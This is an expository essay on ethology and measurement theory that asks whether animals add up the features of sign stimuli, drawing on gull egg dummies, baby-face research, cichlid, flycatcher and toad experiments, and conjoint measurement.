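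Suppose a gull prefers a green egg to a brown one of the same size. The experimenter replaces the brown egg with larger and larger brown eggs until the gull chooses each colour equally often. If this happens when the brown egg is 20% longer (an invented figure), being green affects that gull's choice as much as an extra 20% in length.

This turns addition into a testable prediction. If the features add, the value of an egg is

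**value = f(size) + colour + speckling + shape**

and two eggs that differ only in size and colour balance when

**f(size of brown egg) − f(size of green egg) = value of green − value of brown.**

Speckling and shape cancel out because they are the same for both eggs. So if green is worth 20% in length between two plain eggs, it must be worth the same between two speckled eggs, provided the green egg is the same size in both tests. A value of 20% for plain eggs and 40% for speckled ones would show that colour and speckling interact.

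The function g, which turns the total into a visible response, also drops out. Two eggs with equal totals should be equally attractive whether the gull is keen to retrieve eggs or nearly indifferent to them. In contrast, thresholds and ceilings can distort counts of bites.

If size, colour and speckling multiplied, speckling would cancel out of the comparison just as it does when they add, and the size difference needed to offset green would again be constant. Titration can therefore show that each feature contributes independently of the others, but a constant size difference is not enough to show that the contributions add.

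### What the gulls preferred

The Groningen group published its results on egg recognition in 1982, in the second part of the monograph *The Herring Gull and its Egg*. The first part, on incubation, had appeared in 1970. Juan Delius, an animal psychologist at Bochum who had himself studied the colour preferences of herring gull chicks, summarises the egg preferences in a review of the monograph (Delius, 1984).

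| Feature | What made a dummy more likely to be the one the gull retrieved |
|---|---|
| Size | Larger, from half to twice the length of a normal egg |
| Shape | Egg-like, rather than a cylinder or a prism |
| Background colour | Green, then brown, yellow, blue and red |
| Background lightness | Lighter |
| Speckles | Darker, smaller and more numerous |

The gulls' order of colour preference did not match the colours of their own eggs. Most herring gull eggs have a background close to the brown of the dummies, yet the gulls preferred green. Blue came fourth, although some real eggs are bluish. The least preferred colours also made gulls break off incubation, as red had in Tinbergen's test.

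*Baerends' eggs*, a University of Groningen page about the dummies in its museum, describes the gulls differently, as caring little about speckles or colour and responding to shape and size. They left a flat egg beside the nest and disliked square ones, but eagerly retrieved a big block with rounded corners. Delius's account is the better guide because he was reviewing the detailed results. The two are compatible if colour and speckling have real but fairly small weights. A large difference in size would then outweigh them, and someone watching the birds might well conclude that colour did not matter. Titration is useful here because it can reveal a small preference by offsetting a large one.

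Shape mattered less than one might expect. Gulls retrieved cylinders and prisms less readily than egg-shaped dummies, but they still retrieved them and sat on them. Dummies that were too broad or too long were slightly less effective than normally proportioned ones, unless their size made up for the fault. Substitution predicts this exception, because the value added by large size can offset the value lost through poor proportions.

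The Groningen group varied the size, shape, colour and speckling of eggs together, and the results suggested that each feature contributed additively to how strongly an egg elicited retrieval. This is broader support than Leong's single pair of markings, because it covers four kinds of feature, most of them in several grades, and comes from wild birds on their own nests.

The group then combined the preferred values in one egg. It was half as large again as a real egg and had normal proportions, a green background and dense, dark speckles. The gulls clearly preferred it to real eggs, which makes it a supernormal stimulus, and one that the researchers had assembled from separately measured preferences. That is a more demanding test than finding a supernormal egg by accident. It is a weak test of addition in particular, however, because any rule under which every improvement helps would predict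 that an egg with all the improvements does well. (Why a combination of features can beat the natural object is a matter for the arithmetic of weighted sums.)

The group's standard dummies, made to imitate real eggs, were less effective than real eggs, and Delius thought that the monograph did not explain this adequately. If the gulls had responded only to the sum of size, shape, colour and speckling, a good copy should have done as well as the original. Real eggs presumably had another feature that the gulls responded to and the dummies lacked, perhaps in the surface or the exact shade. The additive rule can accommodate this, but the result shows that the list of features was incomplete. It also means that a supernormal egg had to make up for the missing feature before the gulls would prefer it to a real one.

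### When the measure itself misbehaves

Size works as a common measure only if gulls always prefer the larger egg, and this was not quite true. They generally preferred larger eggs, but also had a weaker tendency to prefer eggs of medium, normal size. The Groningen researchers attributed this to fear of the larger dummies, because of how the birds behaved around them.

If they were right, a gull that turns away from a giant egg may value it highly as something to sit on and still be afraid to go near it. Its choice then reflects two responses, each with its own sum, and the size at which two dummies balance no longer measures the value of either as an egg. This problem should be worst at the top of the size range, where a badly coloured egg must be very big to compete. Measurements from small and medium eggs are therefore more trustworthy than those from giants.

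Fear might also help to explain why Zippelius found no preference for larger eggs. Nervous birds, or a set with many very large dummies, could cancel the preference, as could a different procedure. But defenders of the rule can invoke fear whenever birds choose a smaller egg, so the explanation would need independent signs of fear in the same tests to be convincing.

Learning also interfered. Gulls made to incubate peculiar dummies later preferred to retrieve dummies of that kind, unless this went against a strong spontaneous preference. A series of tests can therefore alter the weights it is meant to measure. The exception suggests that unlearned preferences limit how far experience can shift the birds' choice.

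In some animals, learning may change how features combine as well as their weights. Baerends describes how young of the cichlid *Cichlasoma meeki* follow coloured dummies as they would follow a parent. Young raised in isolation responded almost equally to every colour throughout the four weeks of testing. Those raised with their parents, which are grey and red, lost interest in blue, green, black and plain silver dummies, and eventually responded less to red as well. Dummies that combined silver with red kept their strong effect. The combination had become far more effective than either colour alone, either because the fish now required both colours or because the threshold for following had risen. The position of the red made no difference as long as it formed a single patch, so the young fish had not learned a detailed picture of a parent.

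### Delius's objections

The Groningen group chose each new pair of eggs based on what the gull had done so far, rather than from a fixed list. They called this "playing chess with the gulls" and argued that it was better than conventional mass screening, an argument Delius found cogent. The method lets the experimenter go straight to the pairs that are nearly in balance, which saves time with a wild bird that will tolerate only a limited number of visits.

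But they did not explain their procedure well enough for someone else to repeat it, and the protocols they printed suggested to Delius that many of their choices were arbitrary. This matters more for testing addition than for ranking eggs, because someone who expects green to be worth the same amount on speckled eggs as on plain ones may stop testing when the result agrees and try another pair when it does not. Delius did not accuse the group of this, and remarked that good ethologists are usually better than standard methods. The same could be said of Seitz twirling his rod, but his skill was little help to anyone who wanted to repeat his work.

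Delius also found that the group had not matched the paints on the dummies to the colour scales they had used to describe real eggs, so it is unclear exactly how far the preferred green lay from the natural range. He thought the analysis of the gulls' motivation was sophisticated but hard to follow, and that it did not particularly support the simple model the book finally proposed. The group had produced some of the best evidence for additive features, but they rejected several existing explanations, including simple sensory filters and the innate releasing mechanism, which ethologists had originally proposed to do the adding. Delius found the group's own model rather plain, though closer to reality than the earlier ones.

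His most useful suggestion was that the group feed its data into a modern scaling program. Such a program gives each egg a value v and assumes that the chance of a gull choosing egg A over egg B depends on the difference between their values:

**P(A before B) = F(v_A − v_B)**

Here F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the values are the same. One can fit the choices twice, once with each v restricted to a sum of feature effects and once with extra terms for interactions, such as a bonus for eggs that are both green and speckled. If the extra terms hardly improve the fit, the additive description is good enough, and the margins of error on those terms show how much interaction the analysis could have missed. Delius hoped for a more succinct account than the monograph's many complex tables, and he pointed out that the analysis could still be done.

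### The features of a baby's face

Lorenz extended the summation rule to people. He proposed that a set of infant features, the *Kindchenschema* or "baby schema", releases caring behaviour in adults. His list includes a high, rounded forehead, a braincase large relative to the face, big eyes, round cheeks, short thick limbs, a rounded body and clumsy movements. He argued that an animal with only some of these features can look sweet to us because their effects follow the law of stimulus summation. He called this demonstrable but cited no study at that point.

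His best-known illustration shows the heads of a child, a jerboa, a Pekinese and a robin beside those of a man, a hare, a hound and an oriole. Most people find the first group cuter. But the heads in each pair differ in several features at once, so the drawings cannot show how much the forehead contributes or whether its contribution changes when the eyes are small. A robin appeals to us without having chubby limbs, which shows that no single feature on the list is indispensable. Addition is one of many rules that would explain this.

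In a critical review, Kawaguchi and Waller complain that later researchers use "baby schema" inconsistently. Some use it for the difference between infants and adults, and show people pictures of both. Others use it for how strongly a face shows the features that make it cute. Comparing infants with adults changes every feature on Lorenz's list at once, along with many that are not on it, such as skin texture. Grading faces by cuteness is closer to what a test of summation needs, but only if the experimenter can change one feature without changing the others.

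Modern image editing usually does not work that way. Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *Reported maternal tendencies predict the reward value of infant facial cuteness*, started from the 20 infant faces that people in an earlier study had rated cutest and the 20 they had rated least cute. They averaged the shapes in each set to make two prototypes, then altered 10 other infant faces according to

**cuter face = original face + 0.5 × (cute prototype − less cute prototype).**

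The participants were 200 young women without children. The technique suits the study's purpose of relating women's reported maternal tendencies to how rewarding they found cute faces. Researchers also don't have to decide in advance which features matter. But the technique changes the forehead, eyes, cheeks and chin together, so if the altered faces are more appealing, the result shows that the whole change works but not how its parts combine.

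An experimenter could use the same technique to test features separately, applying the difference to the eyes alone, the forehead alone, both or neither, and asking people to choose between the resulting faces. Five features would need 2⁵ = 32 versions of each face to cover every combination. Choices would be safer than ratings from one to seven, because the rating scale has a ceiling.

The features are also hard to vary separately because they are geometrically linked. Raising the forehead in a head of fixed size moves the eyes down, and enlarging the eyes leaves less room for the cheeks. Some of Lorenz's features are ratios, like the relation of head to body in the nestling experiments, so changing the braincase also changes its proportion to the face. An experimenter would have to define features that can vary separately before testing whether their effects are independent.

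None of this work on baby faces properly tested whether the effects of separate features add up. It supports Lorenz's idea that an infantile shape appeals to adults, but his claim that the separate features obey the summation law remains a conjecture. That claim has much weaker support for baby faces than for gull eggs.

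## Does the sum belong to the animal or to the scale?

Leong measured the near-perfect sum for the eye-bar and the orange patch in bites per minute. Timing the gaps between bites would have given different numbers for the same fish, and those numbers might not have been additive. Nobody knows what unit, if any, a cichlid's nervous system uses to combine features. Any test of addition therefore tests both how the features combine and how the chosen measure relates to the combined result.

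An invented example shows how much can depend on the measure. A fish bites a plain dummy 2 times a minute, a dummy with feature A 4 times, a dummy with feature B 6 times and a dummy with both 12 times.

| Measure | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Both, if the effects add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bites per minute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Seconds between bites | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Logarithm of the bite rate (base 2) | 1 | 2 | 2.58 | 3.58 | 3.58 |

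How A and B seem to interact depends on the scale, even though the bites are the same. A adds 2 bites for the plain dummy and 6 for the dummy with B, so the features seem to strengthen each other. But A shortens the gap between bites by 15 seconds for the plain dummy and by only 5 for the one with B, so on this scale they seem to weaken each other. On the logarithmic scale, A adds exactly 1 in both cases and there is no interaction, because A doubles the biting and B triples it whatever else the dummy carries.

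With only four dummies, there is almost always a scale that keeps the responses in order and makes the effects add. If each feature strengthens the response, with or without the other, the plain dummy gets the weakest response and the dummy with both features the strongest. Scores of 0 for the plain dummy, 1 for the less effective feature alone, 2 for the more effective one alone and 3 for both then make the effects add. These scores preserve the order of the responses however much more often the fish bit the dummy with both features. So the two-by-two test can show that features add in bites per minute, but it cannot show that they fail to add on every scale unless the order of the responses is inconsistent with addition.

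The Groningen group's method of balancing one gull egg against another does not settle whether the gull adds or multiplies an egg's features, because a sum and a product can predict the same balance points.

### Floors, ceilings and mixed groups

An upper limit on the response can turn a product into a sum. If the fish in the example cannot bite more than 8 times a minute, its responses become 2, 4, 6 and 8, which add exactly. A lower limit can hide a sum. Suppose the hidden totals are −3, 1, 2 and 6, which add exactly, but the fish cannot bite fewer than zero times. The experimenter records 0, 1, 2 and 6. Adding the features' separate effects gives only 3 for the pair, so the experimenter reports that the features strengthen each other.

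Zeros are also a problem because zero has no logarithm. A common remedy is to add a small constant to every count, but the choice of constant can affect whether the logarithms add. For counts of 0, 1, 2 and 5, adding 1 gives 1, 2, 3 and 6, whose logarithms add exactly. Adding a half gives 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 5.5, but the last figure would have to be 7.5 for the logarithms to add.

Averaging over animals can produce a sum that no animal performs. If four of ten fish attack anything with feature A, three others attack anything with feature B and the remaining three never attack, then the plain dummy draws no attacks, A draws four, B draws three and the pair draws seven. The totals add exactly, although no fish combines the two features. Averaging can also hide a rule that every animal follows. Suppose two fish each bite the plain dummy once a minute, and A and B each double the rate of one fish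 and quadruple that of the other. The mean rates are then 1 for the plain dummy, 3 for A, 3 for B and 10 for the pair. Multiplying the average effects would give 9 for the pair and adding them would give 5, so the group follows neither rule although each fish multiplies exactly.

The remedy is to show all the dummies to each animal and test the rule on each animal separately. This takes time and brings back the fatigue and carry-over that troubled Seitz.

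### What the order of responses can settle

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out how much one can conclude without trusting the unit of measurement. Their theory is called additive conjoint measurement. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, by Perline, Wright and Wainer, uses clay to illustrate the problem the theory addresses. We can press two lumps together and check that the weight of the result is the sum of their weights, but we can't do the same with two motivations. Luce and Tukey showed that measurement doesn't require physically joining things. If the responses to enough combinations fall in the right order, there is a scale on which the effects add, and the order determines what that scale looks like.

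The simplest requirement follows from the summation formula. Let feature A contribute a₁ when it is present and a₀ when it is absent, let the rest of the dummy contribute b, and let g be any function that never falls as its total rises. If adding A to one dummy strengthens the response, then

**g(a₁ + b) > g(a₀ + b), so a₁ > a₀.**

The b cancels because both sides contain it. Now suppose that adding A to a different dummy, whose other features contribute c, weakens the response:

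**g(a₁ + c) < g(a₀ + c), so a₁ < a₀.**

If a feature raises the response in one context and lowers it in another, no rescaling that preserves order will make the effects add, because an additive feature shifts the response in the same direction in every context. This test uses only the order of the responses, so an experimenter could apply it to the steps of Seitz's cichlid fights as easily as to a count of bites. A feature that always lowers the response, as Leong's orange patch did, passes the test.

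When a feature works in one context and does nothing in another, the evidence against the sum is less certain. Rescaling the recorded responses cannot make the effects additive, because it cannot turn two equal responses into unequal ones. But a threshold or ceiling can make different totals produce equal responses, so the result counts against the sum only if the responses had room to rise and fall.

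We can learn more from the rank order of responses when each feature has three grades. This invented table shows how many times male graylings chased each of nine paper butterflies, which they saw ten times each.

| | No flutter | Slow flutter | Fast flutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Grey | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Dark | 4 | 8 | 9 |

More darkness always helps, and so does more flutter, but no scale makes their effects add. The grey model without flutter beats the pale one with slow flutter, 3 to 2, so going from pale to grey must be worth more than going from no flutter to slow. The dark model with slow flutter beats the grey one with fast flutter, 8 to 7, so going from grey to dark must be worth more than going from slow to fast. Together, these imply that going from pale to dark is worth more than going from no flutter to fast, so a dark model without flutter should beat a pale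 one with fast flutter, but it loses, 4 to 5. This table breaks a rule called double cancellation, so named because the middle grade of each feature cancels out.

Perline and colleagues point out that a table can pass both tests even when no additive scale fits it, and that larger tables have to meet further conditions.

The greater practical difficulty is that Luce and Tukey's conditions must hold exactly, while animals' responses vary by chance. One extra chase by one butterfly would turn that 4 into a 5 and remove the contradiction. Researchers therefore count how often a table breaks the conditions, or use a program by Joseph Kruskal that searches for the rescaling that keeps the scores in order and brings them as close to additive as possible, then measures the remaining discrepancy. Neither method gives the probability that the violations are due to chance.

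Perline and colleagues favour a model by Georg Rasch that fixes the scale in advance and so allows ordinary statistical tests. Its scale is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of animals that respond. This suits all-or-nothing responses such as the graylings' chases. Suppose half the males chase a plain model and 80% chase it with either of two improvements. Adding percentages predicts that 110% will chase a model with both, which is impossible. On Rasch's scale, each improvement multiplies the odds by four, from 1 to 4, so both together would raise them to 16, meaning 94% of males would chase.

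A fixed scale can fit well overall and still fail. Perline and colleagues fitted Rasch's model to nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released prisoners, such as whether they had recently held a job. The overall fit was good, and only one item fitted poorly, but six of the nine items did not keep the same value among people with low and high total scores. The same check on dummies would test whether an eye-bar adds as much to a poor model as to a good one, which a good average fit does not show.

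### Hyperbolas that depend on the graph paper

Alasdair Houston and David McFarland applied this reasoning to motivation in 1976. Ethologists had tried to find out how readiness combines with external stimuli by drawing motivational isoclines, curves like the guppy ones that join equivalent pairs of readiness and stimulus strength. A hyperbola suggests multiplication:

**readiness × stimulus = constant.**

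But taking logarithms gives

**log readiness + log stimulus = log constant,**

which is a straight line on logarithmic axes and looks like addition. The shape of a single curve cannot decide between the two unless there is an independent reason to prefer one pair of axes.

Baerends and his colleagues had no such reason in the guppy study. They built their readiness scale by counting how often each pattern of black markings occurred with three acts, from the first hint of a courtship display to an attempt to mate. The counts put the patterns in a sensible order, but the distances between them depend on the choice of acts. The other axis, the size of the female, is in a physical unit, but a female twice as long need not be twice as strong a stimulus. Baerends himself is cautious about the curves, citing Houston and McFarland.

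The isoclines can show whether any choice of axes would turn the whole family into parallel straight lines. This is the graphical form of the double-cancellation test, and it needs several accurately placed curves close together, whereas the guppy study had three.

Another of Baerends's examples bears on the formula more directly because the effect of colour reverses. W. J. Rowland showed red and greyish-green dummies to male jewel fish, a cichlid whose breeding colour is red. The males usually attacked the green dummies more, but males that had courted red dummies attacked red more than green after Rowland let them spawn with a female. Changing a dummy from green to red thus lowered attack in one internal state and raised it in another. If that is right, the weight of red has to change sign between states, so no scale will let colour add a fixed amount to a single total for attack while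 readiness only strengthens or weakens the response.

The evidence calls for caution because the males' attacks varied greatly between presentations and between males. Baerends suspected that red could hold back attack before spawning, and he thought that behaviour often results from competing tendencies. On that view, each tendency might have its own additive total, and the reversal would arise from the competition between them.

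Readiness could also help experimenters choose a scale. They could raise a male's attack rate with a series of dummies, as Heiligenberg and Kramer did, then test the same eye-bar immediately and again two weeks later, when three-quarters of the gain has gone. If the bar adds the same number of bites per minute both times, its effect and that of readiness add on that scale. If the bar's effect shrinks in proportion to the male's biting rate, the logarithm of the rate is the better scale. The scale would then be fixed before two markings were tested together, so that test could show whether their effects add.

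### The eye-bar and the head-down posture

Heiligenberg, Kramer and Schulz encountered the ambiguity in 1972. They set the black eye-bar on their dummies at different angles and showed the dummies either level or head down, as a threatening male stands. The bar raised the attack rate most when it was nearly parallel to the line of the forehead, and least when it was at right angles to that line. The effect depended on the bar's angle to the dummy's body. Tilting the whole dummy changed the bar's angle to the bottom of the tank, but the same angles to the body still worked best.

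The head-down posture raised the attack rate further, and Heiligenberg and colleagues concluded that its effect might combine with the bar's "additively or multiplicatively". An invented example shows why the two rules are hard to tell apart. Suppose three angles of the bar add 1, 2 and 3 bites per minute to a male's rate when the dummy is level. If the head-down posture adds 1 bite per minute, the increases become 2, 3 and 4. If it multiplies the bar's effect by 1.5, they become 1.5, 3 and 4.5. The two rules give the same result for the middle angle and differ by half a bite per minute at the other two, so an experimenter would have to measure the best and worst angles very precisely, and adding more angles in between would hardly help.

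The part of the result that does not depend on the scale is more secure. The better angles stayed better in both postures, and the posture raised the attack rate. There was no sign of a reversal, which fits a sum on some scale. Leong's earlier result gives a modest reason to think that scale is bites per minute, because the same scale must apply to every pair of features that affect the same response, and the effects of the bar and the patch were nearly additive in those units. But the margins of error in both experiments are wide enough that the features might multiply instead.

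Heiligenberg returned to the question in 1976, and this time the argument turned on separable functions. A response to angle and posture is separable if one can split it into a part that depends only on the angle and a part that depends only on the posture, and then join the parts by adding or multiplying:

**response = p(angle) + q(posture)** or **response = p(angle) × q(posture).**

Even if nobody can tell which equation fits better, finding that either fits means that one curve describes the effect of the angle in every posture, apart from a shift or a stretch. We would expect this if the fish assesses each feature separately and then combines the results. In this sense, Seitz's claim that the features act independently still holds, but whether their effects add depends partly on the scale used to express the numbers.

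An additive response is stronger evidence that an animal adds features than a non-additive response is that it does not. A fish could assess angle and posture separately and add the results, but still give a non-additive response if its biting rises as the square of the total. The square of a sum contains a term in which the two features are multiplied, and that term cannot be split into a part for each. The non-additivity may therefore come from the step that turns the total into a response, so an experimenter has to find out what happens in that step before concluding that the features interact.

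### From mobbing calls to motivation

Eberhard Curio addressed this question in pied flycatchers. In 1969, he and two colleagues worked on how the strength of a bird's mobbing relates to the motivation behind it. He asked how a predator's features combine only afterwards, in his large 1975 study. If response strength is a known function f of motivation, one can convert each response back into motivation and test whether the features' effects add up on that scale.

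In an invented example, a flycatcher's calls per minute rise as the square of its motivation. A dummy with neither of two features draws 4 calls, dummies with one feature each draw 16 and 25, and a dummy with both draws 49. If the features' effects on the call rate added, the last dummy would draw 37 calls (4 + 12 + 21), so the features seem to strengthen each other. But the bird's motivation is the square root of each count, which gives 2, 4, 5 and 7, and on that scale the effects add exactly (2 + 2 + 3 = 7). The apparent interaction comes entirely from the conversion of motivation into calls. If the dummy with both features had drawn 81 calls, the bird's motivation would have been 9 instead of 7, and an interaction would remain after the correction.

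Curio found something like the second case. Over 12 years, he and his helpers presented dummies of a pygmy owl, a male red-backed shrike and a great spotted woodpecker to more than 2,200 territorial birds in Germany and Spain. *The functional organization of anti-predator behaviour in the pied flycatcher* reports that sign stimuli interacted according to a principle he called "stimulus dilation", both in the strength of the mobbing and in the motivation he derived from it. He treated dilation as a special case of "weighted summation", for which he proposed two simple formal rules.

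The name suggests that one stimulus enlarges the effect of another. One way to write such a rule, though not necessarily Curio's, is

**total = base + A + B × (1 + k),**

where A and B are the effects of each feature alone, and k is zero unless A is present. With k always at zero this is Seitz's sum. With k above zero, A adds its own effect and also increases the weight of B, so "weighted summation" would be the wider family of rules in which a stimulus's weight may depend on its company. The opening example fits this description too. Its base is 2 bites, A adds 2, B adds 4, and A doubles B's effect to 8, which makes 12. Since the logarithms of those responses add perfectly, dilation on one scale can be plain addition on another.

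Curio's conclusion therefore depends on how he converted mobbing to motivation. If the true curve were steeper than he thought, some of the dilation he found in motivation would disappear. Comparing predators offers a way to check this. He thought that the separate channels for recognising owls and shrikes lead to the same motivation, so a single conversion has to work for both. He also reported that the features of the three enemies became more complex, or interacted more, or both, from owl to shrike to woodpecker. If owl features nearly add and shrike features clearly do not, over the same range of mobbing, then any rescaling that made the shrike features add would make the owl features stop adding. The interaction would then come from how the birds recognise predators rather than from the unit of measurement.

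Mixed groups are also a concern here. When Curio tested flycatchers repeatedly with the same dummy, each bird tended to keep to the same level of response, so there were lasting differences between birds. A bird's response to one class of object also did not predict its response to the other, as one would expect if some birds are especially alert to owls and others to shrikes. Average responses across such birds can add, or fail to add, for reasons unrelated to how any individual bird processes the features.

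One of Curio's results depends much less on the scale. In a foreign territory the birds almost stopped mobbing shrikes but went on mobbing owls. If the territory subtracted the same amount from every total, this could happen only if the owls' totals were so far above the ceiling for mobbing that the subtraction made no difference. If the birds could have mobbed the owls harder than they did, the territory affected the response to shrikes in particular, and no change of units can make the results fit a single sum.

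## Responses that depend on how features are combined

Changing the scale on which a response is measured cannot make the effects of features additive when a feature strengthens the response in one setting and weakens it in another. The clearest case is prey catching in common toads. A hungry toad turns towards a thin black stripe that moves lengthwise, as a worm would, then stalks it and snaps. When the same stripe moves at the same speed but is at right angles to its direction of movement, the toad sits still.

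### A stripe that is prey in one direction only

Jörg-Peter Ewert, who began this work in the 1960s, placed a toad in a glass cylinder and moved pieces of black cardboard around it against a white background. A toad that treats the cardboard as prey keeps turning to face it, so the number of turns per minute measures the strength of the response. *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes three series of tests, in which Ewert lengthened a small square along its line of movement, across that line, or equally in both directions, with sides from 2.5 to 40 mm.

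| How the square grows | How often the toad turns towards it |
|---|---|
| Along the line of movement | More often as the length increases, up to a limit |
| Across the line of movement | Less often as the length increases, until it hardly turns at all |
| In both directions | More often up to about 10 mm, then less often; the toad avoids very large squares |

A stripe 20 mm long and 2.5 mm wide has the same length, width, colour and speed whichever way it points, so a sum over those four features gives the same total in both orientations. Yet the animal treats it as prey in only one. Extra length raises the response in one orientation and lowers it in the other, so length and alignment fail the order-reversal test on every scale.

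A toad treats a horizontal stripe as prey when it moves sideways but not when it moves up or down, so the toad must relate the stripe's shape to its direction of movement, not to the ground. Toads do not have to learn this distinction. Tadpoles eat plants and lack it, but young toads have it as soon as they leave the water, before they have caught anything.

An additive rule can still fit if the features are instead the stripe's extent along the line of movement (l) and its extent across that line (q). Then l has a positive weight, at least up to a limit, and q has a negative one, and neither weight has to change sign. The rule also fits the squares if the gain from l is larger than the loss from q in small squares and smaller than it in large ones.

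Ewert treats the ratio of l to q as one criterion for prey. A ratio sounds like the opposite of a sum, but its logarithm is a difference:

**log(l/q) = log l − log q.**

Ewert's toads responded differently to squares of different sizes, so absolute size must matter as well as this ratio. A toad that used only the ratio would respond equally to all squares, because l and q are equal in every square.

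The two-by-two test could show whether l and q add, but the crosswise stripe makes the result hard to interpret. In an invented example, a small square draws 10 turns a minute, the lengthwise stripe 25 and the crosswise stripe none. Addition predicts 25 + 0 − 10 = 15 turns for a large square. But a toad cannot turn fewer than zero times, so the crosswise stripe's true total may be well below the point at which turning stops, and any result from 0 to 15 would then fit a sum. A fair test needs stripes short enough to draw at least a few turns both lengthwise and crosswise.

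### Neurons with the toad's preference

The toad's retina does not separate prey from non-prey. When a beetle crosses the visual field lengthwise, as it normally does, the retinal cells that signal to the brain fire moderately. They fire more strongly if an experimenter turns the beetle so that its body lies across its path, although a toad ignores or avoids a beetle moving this way.

Cells that respond most strongly to the stimuli the toad prefers are further along the visual pathway, in the optic tectum, a midbrain area that contains a map of the visual field. Ewert recorded from one type, which he named T5.2, in freely moving toads. As a lengthwise stripe entered the cell's part of the visual field, the cell fired faster and faster, and the toad began to turn shortly after the firing peaked. When the stripe was crosswise, the cell fired only once or twice and the toad stayed still.

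When a toad was inattentive and did not respond to prey at all, its T5.2 cell fired weakly at the lengthwise stripe, but still more than at the crosswise one. Low readiness reduced the cell's response without removing its preference, which supports treating readiness separately from the stimulus.

Ewert thinks the preference comes from two opposing inputs. Other cells in the tectum excite T5.2 cells, while cells in the neighbouring pretectal thalamus inhibit them when an object extends across its line of movement. To test this, he destroyed the pretectal region on the side he was recording from. The T5.2 cell then responded strongly to the crosswise stripe, and the toad turned to catch it.

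However, the damage did more than remove one feature's influence. The cell also fired when there was nothing to see and responded to a larger part of the visual field, and toads with such damage could no longer judge distance. A cell that fires strongly at everything may lose a preference because it cannot fire any faster. The toad's behaviour is better evidence, because the toad now tried to catch something it had previously ignored.

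Excitation from one input and inhibition from another amount to a sum with one negative weight, so the best-known case of a configurational feature may depend on addition and subtraction inside the brain. It may also depend on more than these, since Ewert describes the T5.2 cells' response to squares as a non-linear interaction between l and q.

In 1994, Dicke and Roth proposed a different arrangement, based on salamanders, in which three separate pathways meet only in the hindbrain. One carries size and contrast, another movement, and the third changes in overall light. This would fit Seitz's rule, because the hindbrain could add up the separate contributions. Ewert replied that a toad has to relate shape to movement somewhere, and that the cells that project out of the tectum already carry information about both.

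### Lorenz's two exceptions

Lorenz accepted that animals respond to relations, but he thought that almost every releasing mechanism that uses them relies on several simple relations whose effects add. Young dwarf cichlids, for example, follow their mother partly because of her black and white pattern. The black has to be darker than the background and the white has to contrast with the black, but the absolute brightness of either matters little. Lorenz knew of only two mechanisms that respond to a single, complicated relation.

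Jackdaws attack any creature carrying something black that dangles or flutters, which helps defend a jackdaw that a predator has seized. Lorenz discovered this reaction when he pulled wet black swimming trunks out of his pocket in front of his birds. They attacked a jackdaw carrying a black feather in its beak just as fiercely. He could wave his camera freely because it was rigid, but he had to hide from the birds before pulling the black paper tabs out of his film pack.

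These observations show that limpness matters. They are weaker evidence that the three conditions (black, limp and carried) form one indivisible relation, because the birds would behave in much the same way if each condition added to a total and the threshold for attack was high. Testing a pale cloth in the hand, or a black one hanging from a branch, would help to distinguish these explanations, especially if either drew a weak reaction. But each attack left the birds wary for a long time, which makes a long series of trials impractical.

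The other exception comes from O. Drees's study of jumping spiders. These spiders run towards any small black object, and from a few centimetres away they can see its shape. If the object stands on short, straight legs, the spider leaps on it as prey. If the legs arch up and then bend down, as a spider's do, a male begins to court.

Leg shape here determines which response the spider gives, so the result can fit two separate sums, one for courtship and one for attack. Arched legs might raise the courtship sum and lower the attack sum. The case shows that a feature can be a fairly complex shape, which is a problem for Lorenz's view that innate recognition uses only simple relations. It is weaker evidence against addition, because it does not show how leg shape combines with other features.

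### Conjunction and veto

A conjunction is a rule that requires two features together. The standard example is the tick's bite, which needs both warmth and the smell of butyric acid, although a sum with a high threshold would also explain it. Either rule prevents mistakes. A tick waits on a plant and lets go when something knocks against it, so it bites only things that have moved the plant, smell of butyric acid and are about as warm as a mammal. Very little except a mammal meets all three conditions.

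An additive rule and a strict conjunction differ in how much warmth the tick needs at each strength of smell. Suppose, with invented figures, that under the additive rule the tick bites when smell and warmth total at least 10 units, and that neither can supply more than 8. An object with 8 units of smell then needs only 2 of warmth, while one with 5 units of smell needs 5. Under a strict conjunction, each feature has its own minimum, and more smell never lowers the warmth required.

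Species that add up features in the same way can seem to combine them differently if their thresholds differ. Mitoyen, Quigley and Fusani (2019), in *Evolution and function of multimodal courtship displays*, describe female *Drosophila virilis* fruit flies as responding to courtship only if every element is present. In *Drosophila saltans*, removing any one component, whether visual, acoustic, chemical or tactile, did not change the females' decision to mate. The first species seems to use a conjunction and the second to treat the components as backups for one another, but both could be adding them up. If each of four components contributed 1 unit, a threshold of 4 would produce the first result and a threshold of 3 the second.

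Rowe and Guilford found a similar effect across two senses in young chickens. Neither a warning colour nor the chemical that a distasteful insect gives off deterred the chicks by itself, but the two together did. This is good evidence that testing each component alone can miss an effect. As evidence for a conjunction, it has the same weakness as the tick's response, because two contributions just below the threshold could add up to exceed it. The explanation would fail only if the chicks' aversion to the pair was stronger than that sum could produce.

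A veto is a feature that blocks a response however favourable the other features are. A tall, flat side seems to be a veto for Seitz's fish, because a male courted a plasticine ball but could not complete courtship with a dummy that had such a side. The orange patch on Leong's fish instead has a negative weight, which other features can outweigh.

The flat side is also a signal to fight, so the apparent veto may come from competition between fighting and courtship, each with its own additive total. One test would be to offer a flat dummy to a male that has just fought to exhaustion but is still ready to court. If he completed his courtship, that would suggest the flat side normally interrupts courtship by provoking a fight rather than by vetoing courtship directly.

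### Late signals that work only together

Frogs are a harder case for the rule because a signal's timing can affect whether it works at all. A male túngara frog calls to females with a long whine, often followed by one or more short chucks, and his vocal sac swells as he calls. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Robotic Frogs Help Turn a Boring Mating Call into a Serenade* (2013), females find a whine more attractive if they can also see the sac inflate, a whine with a chuck more attractive still, and a whine with both a chuck and a visible sac most attractive. Addition predicts this order when the signals are correctly timed.

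Ryan Taylor and Michael Ryan then paired a whine with a signal that came too late, either a chuck or a robotic frog inflating its sac. Neither signal made the whine more attractive. But when they added both late signals to the whine, females found the result as attractive as a normal whine and chuck.

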